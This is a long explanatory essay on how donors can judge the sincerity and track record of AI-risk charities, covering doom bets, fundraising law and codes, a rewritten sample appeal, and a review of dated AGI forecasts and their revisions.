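Donors can't directly observe whether a director believes her own warnings, but they can look for things she would be unlikely to do if she didn't, such as betting on them. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the other side has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Caplan, who finds the fear of AI doom fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

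Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, has staked much more. In 2024 he thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90 per cent chance of ending in doom. A donor to animal charities, who put the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million, sent €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He said he was willing to bet up to $250,000. In 2026 he also accepted the terms of the Yudkowsky bet. Caplan (2026) wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to do so between the two bets.

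| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Equivalent interest rate, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 at the end of 2027 | About 21% a year |
| Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | At least 19% a year |

The last column matters because each of these bets resembles a loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked under the 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. His comparison holds up algebraically. If a pessimist who thinks the chance of doom is p takes €10,000 in a bet, he expects to repay (1 − p) × €20,000. If he borrows €10,000 for n years at an interest rate r, he expects to repay (1 − p) × €10,000 × (1 + r)ⁿ. The factor (1 − p) cancels when he compares the two, so his fear of doom doesn't help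 him choose between them. The bet is the better deal only if he would have to pay a higher interest rate on a loan than the one in the table.

Colbourn answered this objection in 2024. He said that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, a rate that might rise. At a steady 10 per cent he would have owed about €14,200 at the end of 2027, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. But he also bet because he thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027, and because he wanted to show in public that he was serious. He also hoped that his own investments would more than double if the world survived. Someone that confident about his investments could take the bet without believing in doom.

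The Yudkowsky bet is even weaker evidence. In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He had therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit Caplan's luck. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Another reader pointed out that $100 over 13 years was a trivial sum for either man.

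Another reader described a bet under the same post that is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book. This reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligence with the wrong aims and the world is not destroyed. The bet is about how dangerous superintelligence would be and has no date, so it is not evidence about whether time is short.

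In his 2026 post, Caplan wrote that he had never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took the view seriously obviously would. This is a fair challenge to someone who is certain that everyone will die in 2028, though even that person might prefer to spend the money on preventing it. It is a weak challenge to most people who worry about AI. For the invented forecaster, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032 and causes extinction is half of 10 per cent, or 5 per cent. Running up huge debts because of a 5 per cent chance of never repaying them would be foolish, so her refusal doesn't show that she is a hypocrite.

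A large bet is therefore modest evidence that the bettor is sincere, and declining to bet is poor evidence of insincerity. Neither shows whether the belief is right. Even the result will tell us little about that. Colbourn will owe the money if he is alive on 31 December 2027, but in 2024 he already thought he had roughly an even chance of having to pay.

### The rules fundraisers already work under

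American fraud law and the British fundraising code differ greatly in how much weight they give to sincerity.

In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed Illinois to pursue a fraud case against fundraisers for a Vietnam veterans' charity. The fundraisers had collected about $7.1 million between 1987 and 1995 and kept slightly more than $6 million. Illinois alleged that their callers told people the money would buy food baskets and help disabled veterans with rent, and told one woman that at least 90 percent went to the veterans. The U.S. Constitution protects asking for donations but not deceiving people to get them.

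"False statement alone does not subject a fundraiser to fraud liability," the U.S. Supreme Court held. Under the test it took from Illinois law, a state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knowingly made a false statement of material fact, meant to mislead the listener and succeeded. A director who truly expects AGI in 2028 would not be liable under this test, even if she turned out to be wrong. The director who wrote "AGI will be here by 2028" while putting the chance at 10 per cent has less protection, because she knew her letter misstated her view. But a state would still have to persuade a court that a prediction counts as a fact.

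The case was about how fundraisers said they would use the money, and that is also where AI risk charities run the clearest legal risk. Even a director who sincerely fears extinction commits fraud if she tells donors their gifts will pay for researchers, knowing they won't and intending to deceive. Spending donations on raising the alarm is lawful if that is the cause people gave to. The justices gave the example of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose fundraising calls also warn people about drunk driving. Merely failing to volunteer the fundraiser's fee is not fraud.

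The British rules are stricter and depend very little on what the fundraiser believes. Under the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, fundraisers must not mislead donors by leaving out information, being inaccurate or unclear, or exaggerating. They must have appropriate evidence for any claim, stated or implied, that people are likely to take literally, and must take reasonable steps to let donors make an informed decision. A fundraiser can therefore break these rules through an honest mistake. The selective letter that warned "AGI could arrive within two years" and left out the odds would probably break the rule on omissions, even though every sentence in it was true.

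There is no separate rule for forecasts, so a charity would have to show that it had evidence for its date. Published forecasts and the reasoning behind them might be enough for "AGI could arrive by 2028, and we think the chance is 15 per cent", but it is harder to imagine enough evidence for "AGI will arrive by 2028". Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they aren't exaggerating when they warn that everyone will die, so they are asking people to take the warning literally. The rule on evidence covers claims meant to be taken literally. If a charity used that passage to raise money in Britain, the regulator might have to decide whether a book-length argument was enough evidence.

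British advertising cases about present dangers have depended on whether the charity had evidence for its claim. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Four top tips for charity advertising* describes a charity that broke the rules because it couldn't support its claim that electromagnetic signals cause several named illnesses. Another charity was allowed to keep its claim about "the UK's biggest child killer" because it had the evidence. Records of past harm can't support a claim about 2028 in the same way.

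The Fundraising Regulator's code bars fundraisers from putting "undue pressure" on people or being unreasonably persistent. It doesn't define these terms precisely, and a fundraiser who faces a complaint gets the chance to explain her approach. The code also bars shocking claims made merely to attract attention. An extinction warning is shocking, but it also describes an AI risk charity's cause, so the word "merely" probably allows it. Under the code, shocking material should also carry a warning. The regulator is blunter in its *Key behaviours expected of fundraisers*, which tells fundraisers not to communicate in a way likely to cause fear or distress. That guidance doesn't replace the code, and its section numbers still follow an older edition.

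CAP's *Fear and distress*, advice from the committee that writes the British advertising rules, allows advertisers to frighten people for a justifiable reason, such as encouraging prudent behaviour, as long as the fear isn't excessive. The ASA's *Voluntary sector advertising* accepts that a degree of shock can be warranted for important causes. A sincere charity could therefore defend a frightening letter, and most of the dispute would be about whether the fear was excessive, which depends on how likely the danger is.

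The code isn't legally binding. The regulator usually publishes its findings against a charity, and can ask the charity to stop using its Fundraising Badge. The code covers fundraising in the UK even by groups that haven't registered with the regulator, but most of the appeals described so far come from American groups.

The US-based Association of Fundraising Professionals (AFP) has a code for its members and certificate holders. Under standard 12, AFP (2023) expects members to ensure that all their marketing and communications are accurate, which would rule out the "will be here by 2028" letter. Under standard 10, they must disclose actual and potential conflicts of interest, which could matter to a charity that quotes experts from AI companies or depends on donations from those companies' staff. Neither standard deals with pressure. The guidelines in AFP's *Code of Ethical Standards* (2024)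 are only suggestions for interpreting the standards, so they contain no ruling on how alarming a letter may be.

### A checklist and a rewritten letter

A fundraiser who wants to send an urgent appeal could check a draft against these points, which combine the rules with the four cases:

1. Name what is urgent: the danger, a chance to prevent it, the charity's bank balance or an offer to donors.
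2. Give any date with a probability, a definition of the event and the name or job of the person whose forecast it is.
3. Keep the chance that AGI arrives separate from the chance that it causes a catastrophe.
4. Include the true fact most likely to put a reader off.
5. State how long the charity's money will last, what a gift would pay for and what happens if the drive falls short.
6. Explain what a donor loses by giving a day late. If the answer is nothing, cut the deadline.
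7. Disclose any interest that might affect the forecast, or the experts quoted in support of it.
8. Show the final wording to the person whose forecast it is, and cut anything she wouldn't say to a colleague.

Here is an invented appeal that fails most of them:

> Time is running out. AGI will be here by 2028, and the people building it admit that it could kill us all. We are humanity's last line of defence. If we don't raise $80,000 by midnight on Friday, this work ends. Please don't be one of those who looked away.

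Suppose the facts are as follows. The research director gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an even chance by the end of 2033. Her colleagues disagree widely about how dangerous it would be. The charity has $360,000 and spends $40,000 a month, so it can carry on for nine months. About a dozen other groups do similar work. The real deadline belongs to a matching donor, who will add up to $80,000 for gifts that arrive by Friday and keep whatever goes unmatched. A corrected letter might read:

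> We are asking for $80,000 by midnight on Friday, because a donor will match gifts made by then up to that amount and keep any money not used for matching. Our research director thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that AI able to do nearly all mental work will exist by the end of 2028, and an even chance by the end of 2033. Many forecasters expect it later. Our staff put the chance that it would then kill most people at anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. We test ways to detect when an AI system is hiding its aims, and about a dozen other groups do similar work. We have enough money for nine months even if we miss the target. The full $160,000 would pay for four more months and let us renew the contract of a researcher who will otherwise leave in March.

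The new letter is still urgent, with a real deadline, a specific loss if the drive fails and a danger most people would find alarming. But it is more than twice as long, and it may raise less money because readers now know the charity can survive without them. Where space is short, the director can keep the figures that matter: "Our research director sees a 30 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. We have nine months' money. A donor will match your gift until midnight on Friday." This version is shorter than the original, and she could link it to the full letter.

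## Dated AI predictions and how they turned out

Once the date of a forecast has passed, a donor can check it. Critics of AI risk groups often say that several dates have already passed and nothing happened. A prediction about AI can have one of five outcomes:

- Passed and wrong. The speaker said that something would happen by a date, or probably would, and it didn't.
- Passed, but only ever given as a chance. The speaker gave a probability below one half, or wrote "could" or "might", and it didn't happen.
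- Revised before the date. The speaker publicly moved the date while it was still in the future.
- Still open. The date hasn't come.
- Never dated. The speaker gave no year, so there will never be a day on which anyone can call the claim wrong.

Only "passed and wrong" is a failure by itself, and even one such miss shows little if the forecaster gave the event a 30 per cent chance, since she expected it not to happen. If she gives 30 per cent to ten unrelated events and none of them happens, donors should start to doubt her, because good estimates would produce that result only about 3 per cent of the time. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but someone who adds two years to the predicted date every two years is in effect making an undated claim. A forecast can be both revised and still open.

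A wrong date matters more to donors if it was in an appeal, because people gave money based on it. But none of the real appeals described so far gives a year for AGI. The closest phrases are "sometime this century", from Soares in 2015, and "the next 5-10 years", from the PauseAI US donor. The dated predictions come almost entirely from essays, interviews and forecasting reports.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts for 2010

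The predictions that most clearly failed are more than 20 years old. Garfinkel (2022) collected them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other clever people who have studied the subject for a long time.

In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly. He reported that the engineer Eric Drexler was suggesting 2013, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so he hoped that superintelligence would come first. He gave no probability, but he was plainly describing what he expected. The technology had not arrived by 2010.

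In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence by 2020 at the latest, and most likely around 2008 or 2010. That prediction was also wrong.

Garfinkel did not present either forecast as part of a donation appeal, but his understanding is that fear of nanotechnology was a large part of the reason for founding MIRI. MIRI's early donors were therefore funding a project based partly on these dates.

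Garfinkel's other examples are less clear-cut. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team of programmers having a few deep insights and writing an AI in a basement. With little computing power, it would improve itself and transform the economy within weeks. Garfinkel thought this very likely to prove wrong, because progress since then has relied on huge amounts of computing power and data. That objection to the basement scenario still holds. He also noted that many researchers no longer found the arguments for a sudden take-off convincing, but this is weaker evidence now. In November 2026 METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and several well-known forecasters now expect very fast progress.

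Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel later admitted that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists a few years earlier, and picked the cases that came to mind. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make large claims have nothing to get wrong. Others thought it unfair to judge Yudkowsky by what he wrote at 20. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and start an organisation to deal with it. Yudkowsky, the field's best-known voice, was wrong in both forecasts for 2010, but this doesn't show how often the field as a whole is wrong.

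Since then Yudkowsky has mostly refused to give dates. While criticising other people's long forecasts, he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". A critic also pointed to his bet with Caplan, which ends in January 2030, and to a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten. The critic took the tweet to imply a date of about 2028. Yudkowsky stated neither as a forecast, so by his own account his main warning has no date.

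### Warnings from 2023

Warnings of human extinction became common in the news in 2023. Weiss-Blatt's review of that year in Techdirt quotes several, including one from Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and one from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Both often speak for the movement.

| Speaker | Words | Date | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
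| Leahy | "I do not expect us to make it out of this century alive" | 2100 | Above one half, by implication | Still open |
| Leahy | "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade" | End of 2029 | None | Still open |
| Tegmark | "There won't be any humans on the planet in the not-too-distant future" | None | None, but stated as fact | Never dated |

People still being alive in 2030 wouldn't disprove Leahy's remark about the decade, because someone who is "not even sure" of surviving may put the danger at 40 per cent or at 2 per cent. Listeners will probably remember "this decade" and forget the uncertainty.

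Tegmark's sentence sounds certain but has no date, so a donor would find it harder to check. Weiss-Blatt quotes it on its own, so her article doesn't show whether he attached a condition, such as companies continuing as they are.

Neither man was asking for donations in these quotations. Weiss-Blatt complains about their political influence. Leahy went on to propose a global "kill switch" to the House of Lords, and Tegmark took part in a US Senate forum on AI.

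### One search for failed predictions

Around the start of 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, searched for the failed predictions that critics kept mentioning. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, for instance, had said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

She first checked five published versions of the accusation, and none cited a specific prediction. She also reread the best-known warnings of 2023, including the Future of Life Institute's letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and Yudkowsky's article in Time. None said that existing systems were an immediate danger or gave a date. Then she asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one that met her standard, which she admitted was high.

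The closest case to a dated prediction in a donation appeal concerns Stop AI. According to a secondhand account, the group's website once claimed that every model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations risked a sudden extinction, and demanded that those models be deleted. The group reportedly removed the claim later. The woman who heard this account couldn't confirm it, but it wouldn't have surprised her. Meta's Llama 2, released in the summer of 2023, probably passed that threshold, and companies have released far larger models since. If Stop AI did make the claim, no extinction has followed, but the group had described only a risk, with no probability or year. Its slogan "AI Will Kill Us All" was also undated. Nobody has produced a donation letter that repeats the alleged website claim.

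Another respondent cited a 2023 report from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, that proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the lower threshold was a mistake, but noted that asking for a rule is different from predicting disaster without it. She also rejected the complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who in 2023 expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a period that ends in 2043.

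Her search has several limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and most of those who follow her share her side of the debate. Most predictions made after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 weren't due by early 2025. Her standard also required a predicted AI catastrophe whose date had passed, which excludes both of Yudkowsky's early failed forecasts, because the 1999 one was about catastrophe from nanotechnology and the 2001 one was about an AI he wanted to build. So she has good evidence that failed, dated predictions of AI catastrophe were rare, but much weaker evidence that the people warning of it forecast well. She also set a test for her own side, writing that if AI able to disempower humanity hasn't emerged within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

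Garfinkel and Hastings-Woodhouse both searched for past predictions after the outcomes were known. *2023 in AI predictions* uses a better method, which makes it harder to remember only the predictions that came true or only those that failed. When its compiler sees a prediction, they set an email reminder for the due date. They also publish the list so that others can add to it and check it later.

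### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-documented case is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

The authors' forecasts were later than the year in the title *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the authors, wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and partly because changing it "would be annoying". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures they thought possible.

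AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of Kokotajlo's and his colleague Eli Lifland's AGI forecasts. They define AGI as an AI better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
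| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Kokotajlo explained that things "seem to be going somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported this as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that it had never been confident of 2027, and that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which made the change look larger.

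The scenario also contained many smaller predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published them beforehand, so readers can check the grades.

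The forecasts shortened again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything, the milestone in the table, before 2028.

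Their biggest reason was METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027" on that measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They investigated why the model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

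"AI 2027" has been revised and is still open. The revisions count in the forecasters' favour because they dated each one and moved the forecast both earlier and later, whereas someone merely postponing a failed prophecy would only move it later. But the forecasts are unstable. A charity that quoted Kokotajlo in January 2026 would have told donors that AGI was as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2030, while one that quoted him and his colleagues in November could have said 2027. An appeal that quotes a forecast should say when the forecaster made it.

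The scenario and its updates were public argument, and the November post asked for a pause in AI development, not for donations. The scenario's title did little to commit its authors to a date, as Alexander's own forecast shows. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045.

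### Forecasters who were too early

Yarrow Bouchard thinks the record should make people doubt that AGI is near. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, gave three examples:

1. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code between June and September of that year.
2. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would automate away all radiology jobs by 2021.
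3. Many executives and engineers expected fully self-driving cars to be widespread long ago, and some of their companies, such as Cruise, have closed or given up.

Amodei's prediction did not come true by the date he gave, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so he looks more early than foolish. Bouchard paraphrases Hinton's claim, and predicting that software will read scans well is different from predicting that radiologists will lose their jobs. But radiologists still have jobs, and the self-driving forecasts were far too early. Bouchard is right that people close to a technology often expect it too soon.

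These predictions are about AI's abilities and how quickly businesses adopt it, not about catastrophe, and none comes from a charity's appeal. They are good evidence against taking an AI executive's date literally, but only indirect evidence about claims by MIRI or PauseAI.

Developments in 2026 have undermined much of the rest of Bouchard's case. She argued that AI had never made a new scientific discovery despite producing trillions of tokens of text, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. She cited a METR study in which an AI assistant made programmers 19 per cent slower, but METR now estimates that AI is greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have also improved rapidly, though she expected they would not.

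Her own forecast is still open. She put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1 per cent and was at least 95 per cent confident of that. Her strict definition requires an AI to be as reliable as a person and to learn from as few examples, so a system could replace most office workers without proving her wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody in 2018 would have believed a description of the AI of 2025, so she should allow for much more uncertainty about the next seven years. She answered that seven years of fast progress had not produced AGI, which was true but doesn't support a figure as low as one in a thousand.

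### Forecasters who were too late

Over the past 18 months, forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results in October. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

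| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
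| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The date forecast for the mathematics event was 28 years too late. Todd had given that event a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, although he was more bullish than most on both tests in the table. He had expected progress, which sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to the old trend, but it didn't. His only forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

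"AI 2027" did well by comparison. Todd repeats its authors' estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and most of them concern tests and sales. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not greatly affect employment or economic output by now. None of the questions in the table was about AI escaping control or killing anyone. Todd's results are strong evidence against people who dismissed fast progress as hype in early 2025, but they don't show that the charities are right about what it will lead to.

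The criticized forecast with the longest timeline came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI risk work. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's report for the organization, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the computing power used to train it with quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs. Its forecast centred on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander wrote that this date "no longer seems plausible" and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He also credited Cotra with seeing that more computing power would produce much better AI, which most of her critics had doubted.

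Yudkowsky and others have been much harsher about people who expected AGI in the 2050s. One defender replied that it would be unfair to call them fools if AGI comes after 2037, and that Cotra deserves credit for resisting forecasts that may prove far too short. That defence looks weaker now than it did before November 2026. Judged by the same rules as the short forecasts, however, the long ones are still open. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Its arrival in 2027 would count against his numbers, because he thought that unlikely, but would not strictly refute them. Those forecasts helped a funder plan its grants, and no appeal to small donors relied on them.

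### Predictions that fall due soon

Other people have shortened their forecasts since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported on 18 November that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many people remained sceptical. In an appeal for grassroots groups a week later, Gates asked donors to act within weeks but gave no year for AGI.

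| Due | Prediction | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic: AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre | None, but stated as expected |
| February 2027 | Kokotajlo, writing in February 2024: AGI | About 50% |
| May to November 2027 | Christiano: AI may take over | A possibility |
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: AI better than the best human AI researchers | "Likely" |
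| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% |
| End of 2029 | Leahy: humanity may not survive the decade | None |
| End of 2032 | Bouchard: no AGI | Over 99.9% |

If 2027 ends without an AI that can outdo the best human researchers, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about something they called likely, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI down. Alexander gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the same date, so its absence would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong. Anyone who checks these predictions will also have to decide what counts as a deliberate slowdown, preferably before the end of 2027.

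## What a missed date costs in trust

Suppose 2027 ends without the AI that Lifland and colleagues called likely. Donors who gave because of that forecast will have to decide how much to trust the forecasters, and the charities that quoted them, next time. A donor who puts numbers on what she believed beforehand can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on new evidence.

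Suppose a donor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a forecaster is reliable, meaning that events he calls 50 per cent likely really are 50 per cent likely. If he is unreliable, she thinks the events he warns of have only a 5 per cent chance, whatever number he gives. He gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and it doesn't arrive. The probability that he was reliable and AGI didn't arrive was 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the probability that he was unreliable and it didn't arrive was 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. Her trust in him therefore falls from 60 per cent to 0.30 / 0.68, or 44 per cent.

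| Chance he had stated | Calculation after a miss | Trust after a miss | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.38) | 59% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.38) | 44% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.38) | 14% | 96% |

How much trust he loses depends on how confident he was. If he said 10 per cent, he loses about one point, because even a perfect forecaster would see nine out of ten such events fail to happen. If he gave 10 per cent to ten unrelated events and none happened, her trust would fall to 47 per cent, still slightly higher than after a single miss at 50 per cent. Overconfidence also risks more trust than it can gain. Compared with saying 50 per cent, saying 90 per cent gains him two more points if he is right and loses him 30 more if he is wrong.

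The starting figures are invented, and a donor who chose different ones would get different answers. For example, a sceptic who began with 20 per cent trust would end with 12 per cent after a forecast made at 50 per cent confidence missed its date.

The donor also has to remember what the forecaster said. If he gave AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2028 and she remembers only "AGI by 2028", she may treat the missed date as a failed 90 per cent forecast and cut her trust in him to 14 per cent, when it should be 59 per cent.

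### The alarm of 2023, seen from 2028

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI governance, worried in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign about AI extinction risk might have succeeded too early. Leading AI scientists and company heads had just issued public warnings, and politicians were staking their reputations on the subject. He guessed that AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. In that case, he wrote, the public would see many benefits and some ordinary harms by 2028 but nothing close to extinction. The alarm of 2023 would start to look silly just as the real danger approached and campaigners most needed governments to listen.

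He suggested that campaigners tell people that nobody knows when such AI will come and that it may well take over a decade. He said they should explain that work has to start now anyway, because such AI could come sooner, choices made today have long-term effects, and the problems need more time than they have had. He also advised them to plan for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken up.

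Several readers disagreed. One wrote that even if AI were still 20 or 30 years from transforming the world, it would be doing impressive things by 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader instead expected people to enjoy useful, well-behaved AI, see none of the predicted harm and conclude that the "doomers" had held back something wonderful. A third doubted that anyone would think AI harmless after enough accidents and scandals, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide.

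The reply about impressive progress has held up best so far. By late 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, many forecasters had moved their dates closer, and the argument over extinction had reached millions of people who had never heard it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's assumption of a long wait looks weaker than it did. If charities had taken his advice, they would have told donors that the danger was probably more than a decade off but could come sooner, and some would now be explaining why they had made it sound so distant.

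But part of what he feared happened early. Around the start of 2025, Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem", at a time when Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse could find hardly any dated predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed. People had heard "AI could kill everyone", watched companies release one chatbot after another, and felt that the warning had failed. Charities can therefore lose trust even if they never gave a date. The worst version of his scenario is still possible, since 2028 hasn't come and AI progress could stall.

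### Valentine's pause in 2028

Two years later, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine proposed using the same year as a test. If 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today", meaning mid-2025, the community around LessWrong would stop and reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine called this a collective stop-loss order, after the orders investors place to sell a share automatically when it falls to a set price, so that they don't talk themselves into holding on. Valentine suspected that the community would otherwise always find that AGI was a little further off than expected but still just around the corner. A friend had compared this pattern to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch.

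Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the test came too early. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and he estimated that the test would make no sense for about 80 per cent of the predictions on record. Another commenter proposed 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then. Valentine, who had mostly heard people worry about the next few years, hadn't known that so many forecasts were this long and accepted that a shared review date was harder to choose than it had seemed.

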